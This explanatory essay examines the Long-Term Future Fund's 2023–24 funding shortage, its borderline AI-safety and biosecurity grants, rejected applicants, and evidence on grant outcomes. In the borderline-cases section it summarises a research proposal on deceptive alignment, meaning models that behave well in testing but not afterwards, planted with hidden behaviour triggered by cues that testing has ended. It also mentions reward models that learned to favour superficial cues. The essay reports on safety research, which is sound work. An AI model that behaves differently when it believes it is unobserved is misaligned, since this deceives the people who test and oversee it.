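The fund paid for similar work during the shortage. Zhang and colleagues list $70,000 in August 2023 for six months of study towards alignment research, and $40,000 in October for six months of research on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne. In September the fund gave $7,700 for a three-month unpaid internship in AI governance. The managers had therefore not ruled out career changes, singular learning theory or entry into policy, but were choosing between applicants within each area. The brief descriptions don't show why some applicants were funded and others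 weren't.

One real grant from the same period was also a close decision. The fund gave $40,680 towards a Stanford master's degree in computer science for someone who wanted to do technical work that would help with AI governance. Some managers doubted the proposed research and were unsure about paying for master's degrees at all. They compared the applicant with borderline graduates of SERI MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, and decided the applicant was better at finding a direction and working without supervision. They also thought a university would provide more social support than independent research, though probably less mentoring in alignment. The student later finished early and did not need the whole grant.

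The fund paid for little policy work. A reader of the payout report asked why almost all the grants were technical. The reply was that the fund received few policy applications, and that many applicants would do better to join an established policy organisation than to work alone. The fund also found it hard to publicise some policy grants because of their association with effective altruism. It often referred policy applicants to other funders, so its rejection was less likely to end a policy project.

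Zhang described two more near misses shortly before Parikh's list came out. One applicant wanted $50,000 to spend six months applying theories of agency to existing machine learning models. These theories try to define what it means for a system to pursue goals. An expert the managers respected had recommended the applicant very strongly, but the managers narrowly voted against the grant. The other applicant, a mathematical physics graduate with high marks and a strong reference, wanted $5,000 for three months of research on how AI systems could learn human values in a form people can inspect. The managers turned the request down partly because they doubted the problem was tractable.

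### The borderline cases of November 2024

The list that Linch published a year later has nine cases, seven on AI and two on biosecurity.

| Project | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PhD research on how predictable AI systems are | 3 years | $175,000 |
| Standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 10 months | $105,000 |
| A benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models | 3 months, 3 people | $65,000 |
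| Research on deception and language models' understanding of time | 6 months | $60,000 |
| AI safety community-building in Southeast Asia | 1 year | $50,000 |
| Research on how coalitions form in AI governance | 8 months | $40,000 |
| Doctoral research on biotechnology security | 1 year | $40,000 |
| Finishing a book on international law and AI governance | 4 months | $25,000 |
| Replacing parts of a language model with readable programs | Part-time | $6,000 |

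These add up to about $566,000, with a median of $50,000. The list includes both accepted and rejected projects, so the total is not the cost of the work the fund turned down. The list's closing note is ambiguous, and a reader asked whether the fund had rejected all of them and whether asking for 10% to 25% less would have changed the result, but nobody answered in the comments.

The research about time was meant to create realistic tests for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing but not afterwards. A system might do this if it could tell from the events in a text that testing had ended. The researcher planned to train models with hidden behaviour that appears when the data changes in this way, then see which safety techniques remove it.

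The cheapest project was weekend work for a researcher with a full-time job in industry. It would use sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal activity into many separate signals, each active only some of the time. The researcher would write a short Python program to predict when a given signal is active, replace the signal with the program's predictions, and measure how much worse the language model became at predicting text. If it became only slightly worse, the program would be a good explanation of what that part of the model does.

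The most common requests in the second list are still for individual stipends, but the list also includes a three-person team and an organisation with more than 250 active members. No applicants ask for money simply to enter policy or prepare for interviews, and their records generally look stronger. The law book's author, for example, had already advised international bodies and found other funding for the earlier chapters.

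The fund's bar fell between the two autumns, and the differences between the lists are not good evidence that the fund had become stricter or its applicants better. The managers did not choose the nineteen cases at random, and in the second list they wrote more about what applicants had achieved. The medians are also sensitive to which cases were chosen. Among the AI cases alone, they are $40,000 in 2023 and $50,000 in 2024, but with samples of nine and seven, changing one or two cases could remove the difference.

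### What the managers wanted to fund

Chan and Habryka, the two managers Linch quoted in the August 2023 appeal, had read the real applications. Chan wanted to approve between a third and a half of his batch. If the fund had approved that share of the 672 applications it fully evaluated from May 2023 to March 2024, it would have made 224 to 336 grants instead of 159. At the average grant size, the extra 65 to 177 grants would have cost about $2.5 million to $6.7 million.

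The lower end of that range is close to the $2 million to $3 million in extra money that Chan thought the fund could use. His batch may have been better than average, and other managers could have outvoted him because the fund required a high enough average score. Still, Chan wasn't unusually generous by the fund's past standards, since it had approved half of such applications in the sixteen months before May 2023.

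Habryka stressed that good projects by people finishing SERI MATS could fail if the money arrived three months late, because they might have to take other jobs in the meantime. He expected a substantial number of urgent applications to go unfunded, and thought donations in August were worth substantially more than donations in December, when larger funders would probably have stepped in.

Some of these people did get money. Zhang and colleagues list at least fifteen grants from May 2023 to April 2024 for research connected with the programme, together worth about $457,000. Only four are from August to October 2023, the months Habryka was worried about, none are from November or December, and seven are from March and April 2024. People apply for extensions when their group finishes, so the programme's timetable explains part of this pattern. The list also doesn't show how many others applied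 that summer and got nothing.

### When the bar fell again

The strongest evidence that the fund turned these projects down for lack of money is that, after the appeal, the bar was back at about its early 2023 level by the next payout report. Zhang and colleagues told donors that applications previously just below the bar should now be just above it, and that for the next few months donors should think of the November list as grants the fund would narrowly accept.

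By the spring, Zhang was telling donors that the shortage had eased, even though this gave them less reason to give. Because the fund had more money, a new application as good as the lie detector proposal would now probably get its $50,000. This supports Parikh's explanation that he had turned the ten projects down for lack of funds, and it is more convincing than the same statement made during a fundraising campaign.

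The dates of the grants fit this explanation. The list has eight grants worth $400,000 in August 2023 and eight worth $165,000 in September. It has nineteen worth $514,000 in October, after the first donations from the appeal had come in. The number then falls to seven a month until March 2024, which has sixteen worth $1.12 million. Two large grants make up just under half of the March total, but the fund could hardly have afforded them the previous summer. These figures leave out grants that recipients kept private and a few others without dates.

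Zhang was making a prediction about future applicants, however, and did not report that the fund had gone back to the people it had rejected. During the six-month wait, the software engineer might have returned to industry and the government job might have gone to someone else, in which case the lower bar in April would have come too late for those projects.

Lack of money explains some of the rejections better than others. The fund could have found $7,000 for the social norms project by slightly cutting one larger grant, so the managers must have thought even this small amount would do more good elsewhere. The shortage still mattered, because a larger budget would have covered more of those better uses, but so did the managers' doubts about tractability or the applicant. On the Australian project on nuclear war, they disagreed about how important the problem was compared with other risks,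 and the vote was very close.

Parikh was not certain that small projects were the best use of the fund's money. In a note to the November list, he said he was seriously considering looking into what established organisations would do with more funding, to decide whether the LTFF should support them instead. He thought they would also take much less work to evaluate per dollar granted. If their next projects were better than the ten on his list, rejecting the ten might have been right even if the fund had had more money.

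### Why interpretability became harder to fund

The fund was raising its standard for mechanistic interpretability while its general bar was falling. Zhang and colleagues called the increase mild or moderate. The managers still liked the work, but other funders were now paying for more of it, so an LTFF grant was less likely to determine whether a project got funded.

Several of the fund's grantees had worked on sparse autoencoders and found signals inside language models that people could easily interpret. Anthropic published similar research, and Zhang believed that the company later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. He considered both groups' work among the most important progress in AI safety in 2023.

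A senior researcher who read a draft of the payout report strongly disagreed with Zhang about the independent work. The two groups had published at around the same time, but the researcher thought only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the method worth pursuing. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the technical knowledge to settle it. If the researcher was right, AI companies could make much of this progress without the fund, which is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere. The grants may still have been useful as training, since some recipients apparently went on to do the same work at Anthropic.

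The new standard makes Zhang's promise about the November list less certain. Four of the nine AI projects involve interpretability: the singular learning theory research, the PhD, the software engineer's move and the chess model. Together they cost $305,000, or about 69% of the money for AI. Not all of this work was mechanistic interpretability, and the change in standard was modest, but an applicant who had just missed the old bar could clear the new general bar and still be turned down because of the project's subject.

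The fund kept supporting interpretability research. Its largest listed grant was $275,000 in March 2024 for a platform for interpretability research on language models. In April it gave $60,000 for six months of mechanistic interpretability work on Mamba, a type of language model built differently from most. The weekend project on sparse autoencoders was still close enough to the funding bar to appear in Linch's list that November.

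Other funders also set different standards for different subjects. When Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals for technical AI safety research, it described 21 areas, starred its favourites, and marked others as having a high bar. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid the high-bar ones and preferably choose a starred one.

By August 2026, much of the work on the November list was becoming easier to fund elsewhere. Parikh wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical safety, career changes, policy and building up the field. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. Nine of the ten projects would fall within that range, and the $7,000 project researching social norms would fall below it.

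## How strong is the evidence that good projects went unfunded?

There is good evidence that the LTFF turned down projects in 2023 that it would have funded if it had had more money, but much less evidence that those projects were valuable or that the work never happened. A rejected project might have had a flaw that the managers kept private, or might have achieved nothing even with a grant. The applicants might also have found money elsewhere or done the work without any.

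### What the fictional examples can prove

Parikh based each of his ten near misses from November 2023 on one to three applications, so the list draws on at most 30. At the average rate for that period, the fund received about 225 applications in three months and rejected about 180. So the list covers at most a sixth of the rejections, and Parikh picked it from the most promising ones.

Blending can also make an example look better than any real application. Suppose one applicant has excellent publications and a vague plan, while another has a clear plan and no publications. A writer who merges the two to protect their identities may end up describing an applicant with excellent publications and a clear plan. Parikh and Zhang may have been careful to avoid this, but outsiders can't check. The descriptions also give many more reasons for each grant than against it.

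One reader suggested including some grants from just above the bar, so that the list would discourage fewer applicants. This would also have let donors compare the two groups. If the near misses were about as good as the weakest projects the fund accepted, as the managers thought, the best way to judge them is to see how accepted grants turned out.

That record is incomplete. Grantees who stayed out of the first payout report received about 12% of the money the fund paid out in that period. In the second period, grantees who stayed out of the report or were listed anonymously received 27% of the grants and about a quarter of the money.

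Bergal ended compulsory public reporting while she was chair. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she explains that this gave the fund access to better grants, and that she cared more about making good grants than about adding to public knowledge. Some early-career grantees may not have wanted a public link to effective altruism. A few grantees had research that could be dangerous to publicise, but a manager said in the comments on the first payout report that such cases were very much in the minority, and didn't want to use them as an excuse.

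In the same discussion, a manager raised the idea of letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants. A commenter replied that this would change nothing unless almost everyone did it, since the fund could pay for its private grants out of the unrestricted money. The manager thought it would have an effect before that point. If private grants take 10% of the budget and 80% of donations are restricted, half of every unrestricted dollar goes to private grants, which might discourage the donors who still give without restrictions.

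### When a promising application has a hidden problem

Six days before the funding appeal, Zhang (2023) warned new donors in *Select examples of adverse selection* about projects that other funders had already seen. Adverse selection here means that projects still looking for money are unusually likely to have been turned down for a good reason. The reason often stays private because publishing it could expose confidential information, hurt the applicant or discourage others from applying.

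Zhang had seen most of his examples at the LTFF, though he changed details and merged some cases. In one, an academic proposed promising-sounding research on existential safety in a field that none of the managers knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the applicant was presenting a common line of inquiry as new. Another application had endorsements from several community members, but after reading it closely the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable.

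Two other applicants had received LTFF grants before. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. The other's results were mediocre, which Zhang thought was perhaps the most common reason for rejection among his examples. In a more serious case, he looked into rumours about an applicant and found enough problems with their integrity or character that he wasn't comfortable recommending a grant. He gave plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of what he meant.

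Zhang also described a case where he had been too cautious. He had minor concerns about an applicant's history and began to investigate. He then learned that another grantmaker had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of his concerns had come true.

These cases are a good reason not to assume that the shortage explains every rejection of an impressive application to the LTFF. They cast less doubt on Parikh's list, because he presented those ten projects as ones the fund would support with more money, and more donations would not make an applicant who had faked data acceptable. Zhang himself wrote that the main reason for rejection was that the expected results didn't justify the cost. The lie detector proposal on Parikh's list is a mild example of this problem, since the applicant's earlier results were fairly good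 but not outstanding.

A commenter objected to funders sharing such judgements privately. The commenter argued that faked data warranted a public statement, but that one acquaintance's opinion of someone's research should not spread from funder to funder when the applicant might never hear of it. Zhang wanted to give more feedback but gave priority to more urgent work. He had once written fairly detailed comments for an applicant, but colleagues persuaded him not to send them.

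Someone from Manifund questioned whether filtering out bad projects was worth much effort. Suppose one project out of 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and 95 do nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of net good, while a funder who tries to choose the best ten may miss the one good project. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm. The commenter thought the first case was closer to reality, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and the best often don't look impressive at the start.

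The commenter's example was Manifold, the forecasting company that Manifund grew out of. The startup investor Y Combinator had turned it down, and so had an effective altruist programme in the Bahamas. The LTFF supported it, and Bergal lists it among the fund's "great" grants. Experienced funders can therefore reject projects that others come to admire, and the LTFF presumably did too.

### Did rejected applicants find other money?

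Many of the projects in Zhang's examples later got money from other grantmakers or private donors. Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could act faster. The manager checked and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of these projects. Rejection by the LTFF didn't always keep a project from getting funded. But Zhang chose his cases to illustrate this kind of mistake, so they can't show how often it happened.

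Zhang and colleagues describe a strong applicant who found money elsewhere during the shortage. The unnamed applicant wanted a year's stipend for independent research on security risks from new biotechnology. While the LTFF was still evaluating the request, the applicant secured outside funding for most of the year, and the fund paid the remaining $17,000. Zhang thought this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least one of the top three.

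But this applicant had a rare combination of skills, good connections, and support from both advisers Zhang consulted. A recent graduate with a borderline proposal would have had a harder time.

The LTFF referred only two grants, worth $501,000 together, to other funders in the sixteen months to April 2023, and at least two more in the following eleven months. It did not approve 666 of the 825 applications it counted in that second period. Managers may have informally pointed many more applicants to other funders, but neither payout report shows how many of them got money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants or Manifund.

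Funders compared notes to some extent. According to a comment on Zhang's post, the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing so fairly regularly for about a year. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed about two of its first twenty or so grants.

A founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, a platform that tries to reward donors who spot good projects early, had heard funders reason that if the LTFF hadn't funded a project within its remit, something must be wrong with the project. That inference became much less reliable once the fund was raising its bar because it was short of money. A rejected applicant who had received no feedback couldn't prove to the next funder that the shortage was the reason.

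Some people also worked without a grant. Bryce Robertson was volunteering full-time for Alignment Ecosystem Development before the LTFF funded his position. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already finished and posted the main results of their research on steering language models when the fund gave them $40,000 to turn it into academic papers. In cases like these, a rejection may delay the work or leave the result less polished, but the loss could still be large if the volunteer eventually ran out of savings.

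A participant in a later discussion quotes Parikh as writing, in a critical response to another fund, that funders had enough money that many of the projects they turned down had little upside or seemed harmful. This suggests that few good projects went unfunded, though "many" leaves room for some. The remark is hard to reconcile with his November 2023 list if he was describing the same months, but it is consistent with the list if he meant the time after the match had refilled the fund.

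The fund turned down a few applicants for reasons other than a lack of money. In the discussion under the August appeal, Zhang mentioned a small number of grants he liked that the fund couldn't make because of legal or public-relations concerns. For the most promising ones, a manager tried to introduce the applicant to another funder.

### How did comparable grants turn out?

The most systematic check of the fund's results covers grants from well before the shortage. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants at least two years after the fund had made them and judged how each had gone.

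| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information had also gone well, the share would be 74%. At these rates, between five and seven of the ten projects on Parikh's list would have met expectations.

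This is only a rough guide. Sempere relied mainly on quick searches of Google and two forums, left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest, and kept most of the individual judgements private to avoid hurting people. The searches missed work that was unpublished or hard to find, as he discovered when he followed up on some grantees. The fund also had different managers and far fewer applications in 2018 and 2019.

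Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they were applying for did significantly better. This is a reason to be more optimistic about the lie detector researcher than the software engineer who wanted to move into AI safety. It also supports the managers' habit of giving weight to track records, though newcomers can't build a track record if nobody pays for their first attempt.

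The share of successful grants may matter less than whether a few were extremely valuable. One participant in a 2024 discussion thought that one huge success in every ten grants could be enough to justify the fund's approach. At that rate, Parikh's ten projects would have had a 65% chance of including at least one huge success, but nobody has measured the real rate.

Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant illustrates how much a small sum could achieve. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. He used a method called sandwiching, in which a non-expert who can't judge the model's answers provides the training data and an expert then tests the model. Clymer and his co-authors found that the reward models, which score answers during training, did not naturally learn to base their scores on whether an answer followed the instructions.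 They gave higher scores to answers that resembled ordinary internet text, even on questions where the model could very probably have identified the right answer.

Clymer was new to technical safety research, so his application may have looked much like some that the fund rejected, such as the one from the social norms researcher on Parikh's list, who wanted $7,000 to prepare a paper. But Zhang chose to write about Clymer's grant after it had succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often similar grants succeed.

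The work on sparse autoencoders shows why even a scientific success can be hard to credit to a grant. The fund had supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, and Cunningham was first author on their team's paper. But if the senior researcher who disputed Zhang's account was right, Anthropic's work would have persuaded the field to pursue the method even without Smith and Cunningham.

In July 2022, the fund granted Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Two years later there was no game, and a forum user called Nicolae criticised the grant in *Review of Past Grants* (2024). The manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the lack of a game made the grant bad in retrospect, and probably wouldn't have made it again, partly because less money was available.

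Another manager believed the developers had put in the hours they promised. The fund had not tied payments to milestones, which it might have done if money had been tighter. The grant was made before FTX collapsed, when the bar was 2.0, and is some evidence that some of the projects the higher bar excluded were not very valuable. However, it is one grant, and Nicolae chose it because it looked bad.

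Nicolae also thought donors expected the fund to be as rigorous as GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed cost-effectiveness estimates. The managers said it was not. One pointed out that GiveWell's average grant was more than $5 million, over a hundred times the LTFF's, and that the LTFF put correspondingly less work into each decision.

### The retrospective evaluations

The fund could have answered many of these questions by following up its own grants. In the summer of 2023, a reader of the first payout report asked how many people with upskilling grants, which pay someone to learn a field before working in it, were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund was evaluating past grants and hoped to share figures in a few months. The fund's own brief checks suggested that the grants were often pretty useful. The managers wanted outside groups to do most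 of the evaluation, to reduce bias.

In the following year's discussion of the video game, a manager said the fund had commissioned some work of this kind and was unhappy with the results. The manager suspected that a better attempt should be a priority for the next six months, but didn't say whether the problem was the quality of the evaluation or its findings about the grants. Parikh did not mention any such evaluation when he announced the fund's end in *Closing the LTFF* in August 2026.

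The managers had some evidence about how grants turned out, since grantees sent in progress reports every six months. One commenter suggested spending 2% of the fund's grant money on an outside evaluator, and estimated that this would come to $60,000 for three years of grants, assuming a budget of $1 million a year. The fund was much bigger than that, and 2% of what it paid out from January 2022 to March 2024 would have been about $350,000, enough for a fairly thorough study. That money would also have paid for about nine average grants, at a time when the managers were turning down projects they liked.

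In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF's successor promises regular reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The announcement also calls the LTFF highly impactful, but offers no evaluation to support this.

### What insiders and outside evaluators thought

When Bergal stepped down in 2023, her best guess was that the fund had done a fair amount of good. Her criticisms were mostly about how it treated applicants, and she had no particular reason to think its grants had gotten worse. But she also wrote that discussion among the managers had declined. With one person evaluating most applications, the fund might easily have missed an unusual but good project.

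A former manager said that the fund moved money mainly within existing social circles, with relatively little supervision. If that is true, some of the best rejected projects may have come from people the managers didn't know. These projects probably wouldn't appear on a list of near misses, because the managers would have scored them too low.

The main outside assessment from the time of the shortage is favourable. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to give, recommended the LTFF to donors and allocated half of a new fund's budget to it. It found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It also thought that donations were more likely to be cost-effective because the LTFF had so much room for more money.

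This supports the managers' claim that they were short of money, not good applicants. But the evaluation was brief, averaging about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can also criticised the quantity and quality of the reasoning that LTFF managers recorded for their grants, and poor records limit what an evaluator can learn about why a fund chose one project over another.

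Giving What We Can did not reassess the LTFF in 2026. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it says that donations made to that fund before October will still be split between the LTFF and a fund run by Longview, because it believes both can spend the money well in their final rounds. It won't apply its 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* page gives early 2027 as the likely date for evaluating the new fund.

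### Could the projects have done harm?

A project can achieve its goal and still make the world more dangerous. The research by Thiergart and MacDiarmid provides a new way to steer language models, which is useful for safety. It could also make these models more profitable and so speed up development of more powerful ones. Zhang guessed that the fund was right to support it, but he and other managers often found such decisions difficult.

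The potential donor sapphire raised the fear on LessWrong that AI safety was a front for advancing AI. Zhang replied that he doubted anyone trying to improve the far future could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good overall, though he warned that these numbers were very unstable. Habryka was also very worried. He thought the field was unlikely to be a front, but found it more plausible that AI companies and people in effective altruism's network had captured it and were using it to build their own influence.

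Zhang and colleagues later told donors that they could not give strong assurances that the fund's work was good. They added that the managers who joined the discussion were probably more pessimistic than the fund's typical manager.

If a project has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equally large harm, its expected value is 0.6 minus 0.4, or only a fifth of the possible benefit. At 70%, it is two-fifths. A donor who estimates the loss from a rejected project by imagining it succeeding should therefore lower that estimate a great deal, even before allowing for the chance that the project achieves nothing. The same uncertainty applies to the grants the fund did make, so it isn't a reason to think the managers should have chosen differently.

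Turning people down could also do harm. Chan, who was evaluating many of the fund's AI safety applications that summer, guessed that the shortage was sending more researchers to Anthropic. He knew of people interviewing there for jobs that involved making AI more capable, because they wanted some connection to safety and a minimum of financial security and had few other options. He wanted to support some applicants whom he expected the fund to turn away, and he strongly suspected that a grant would have made a good fraction of them significantly less likely to join a leading AI company.
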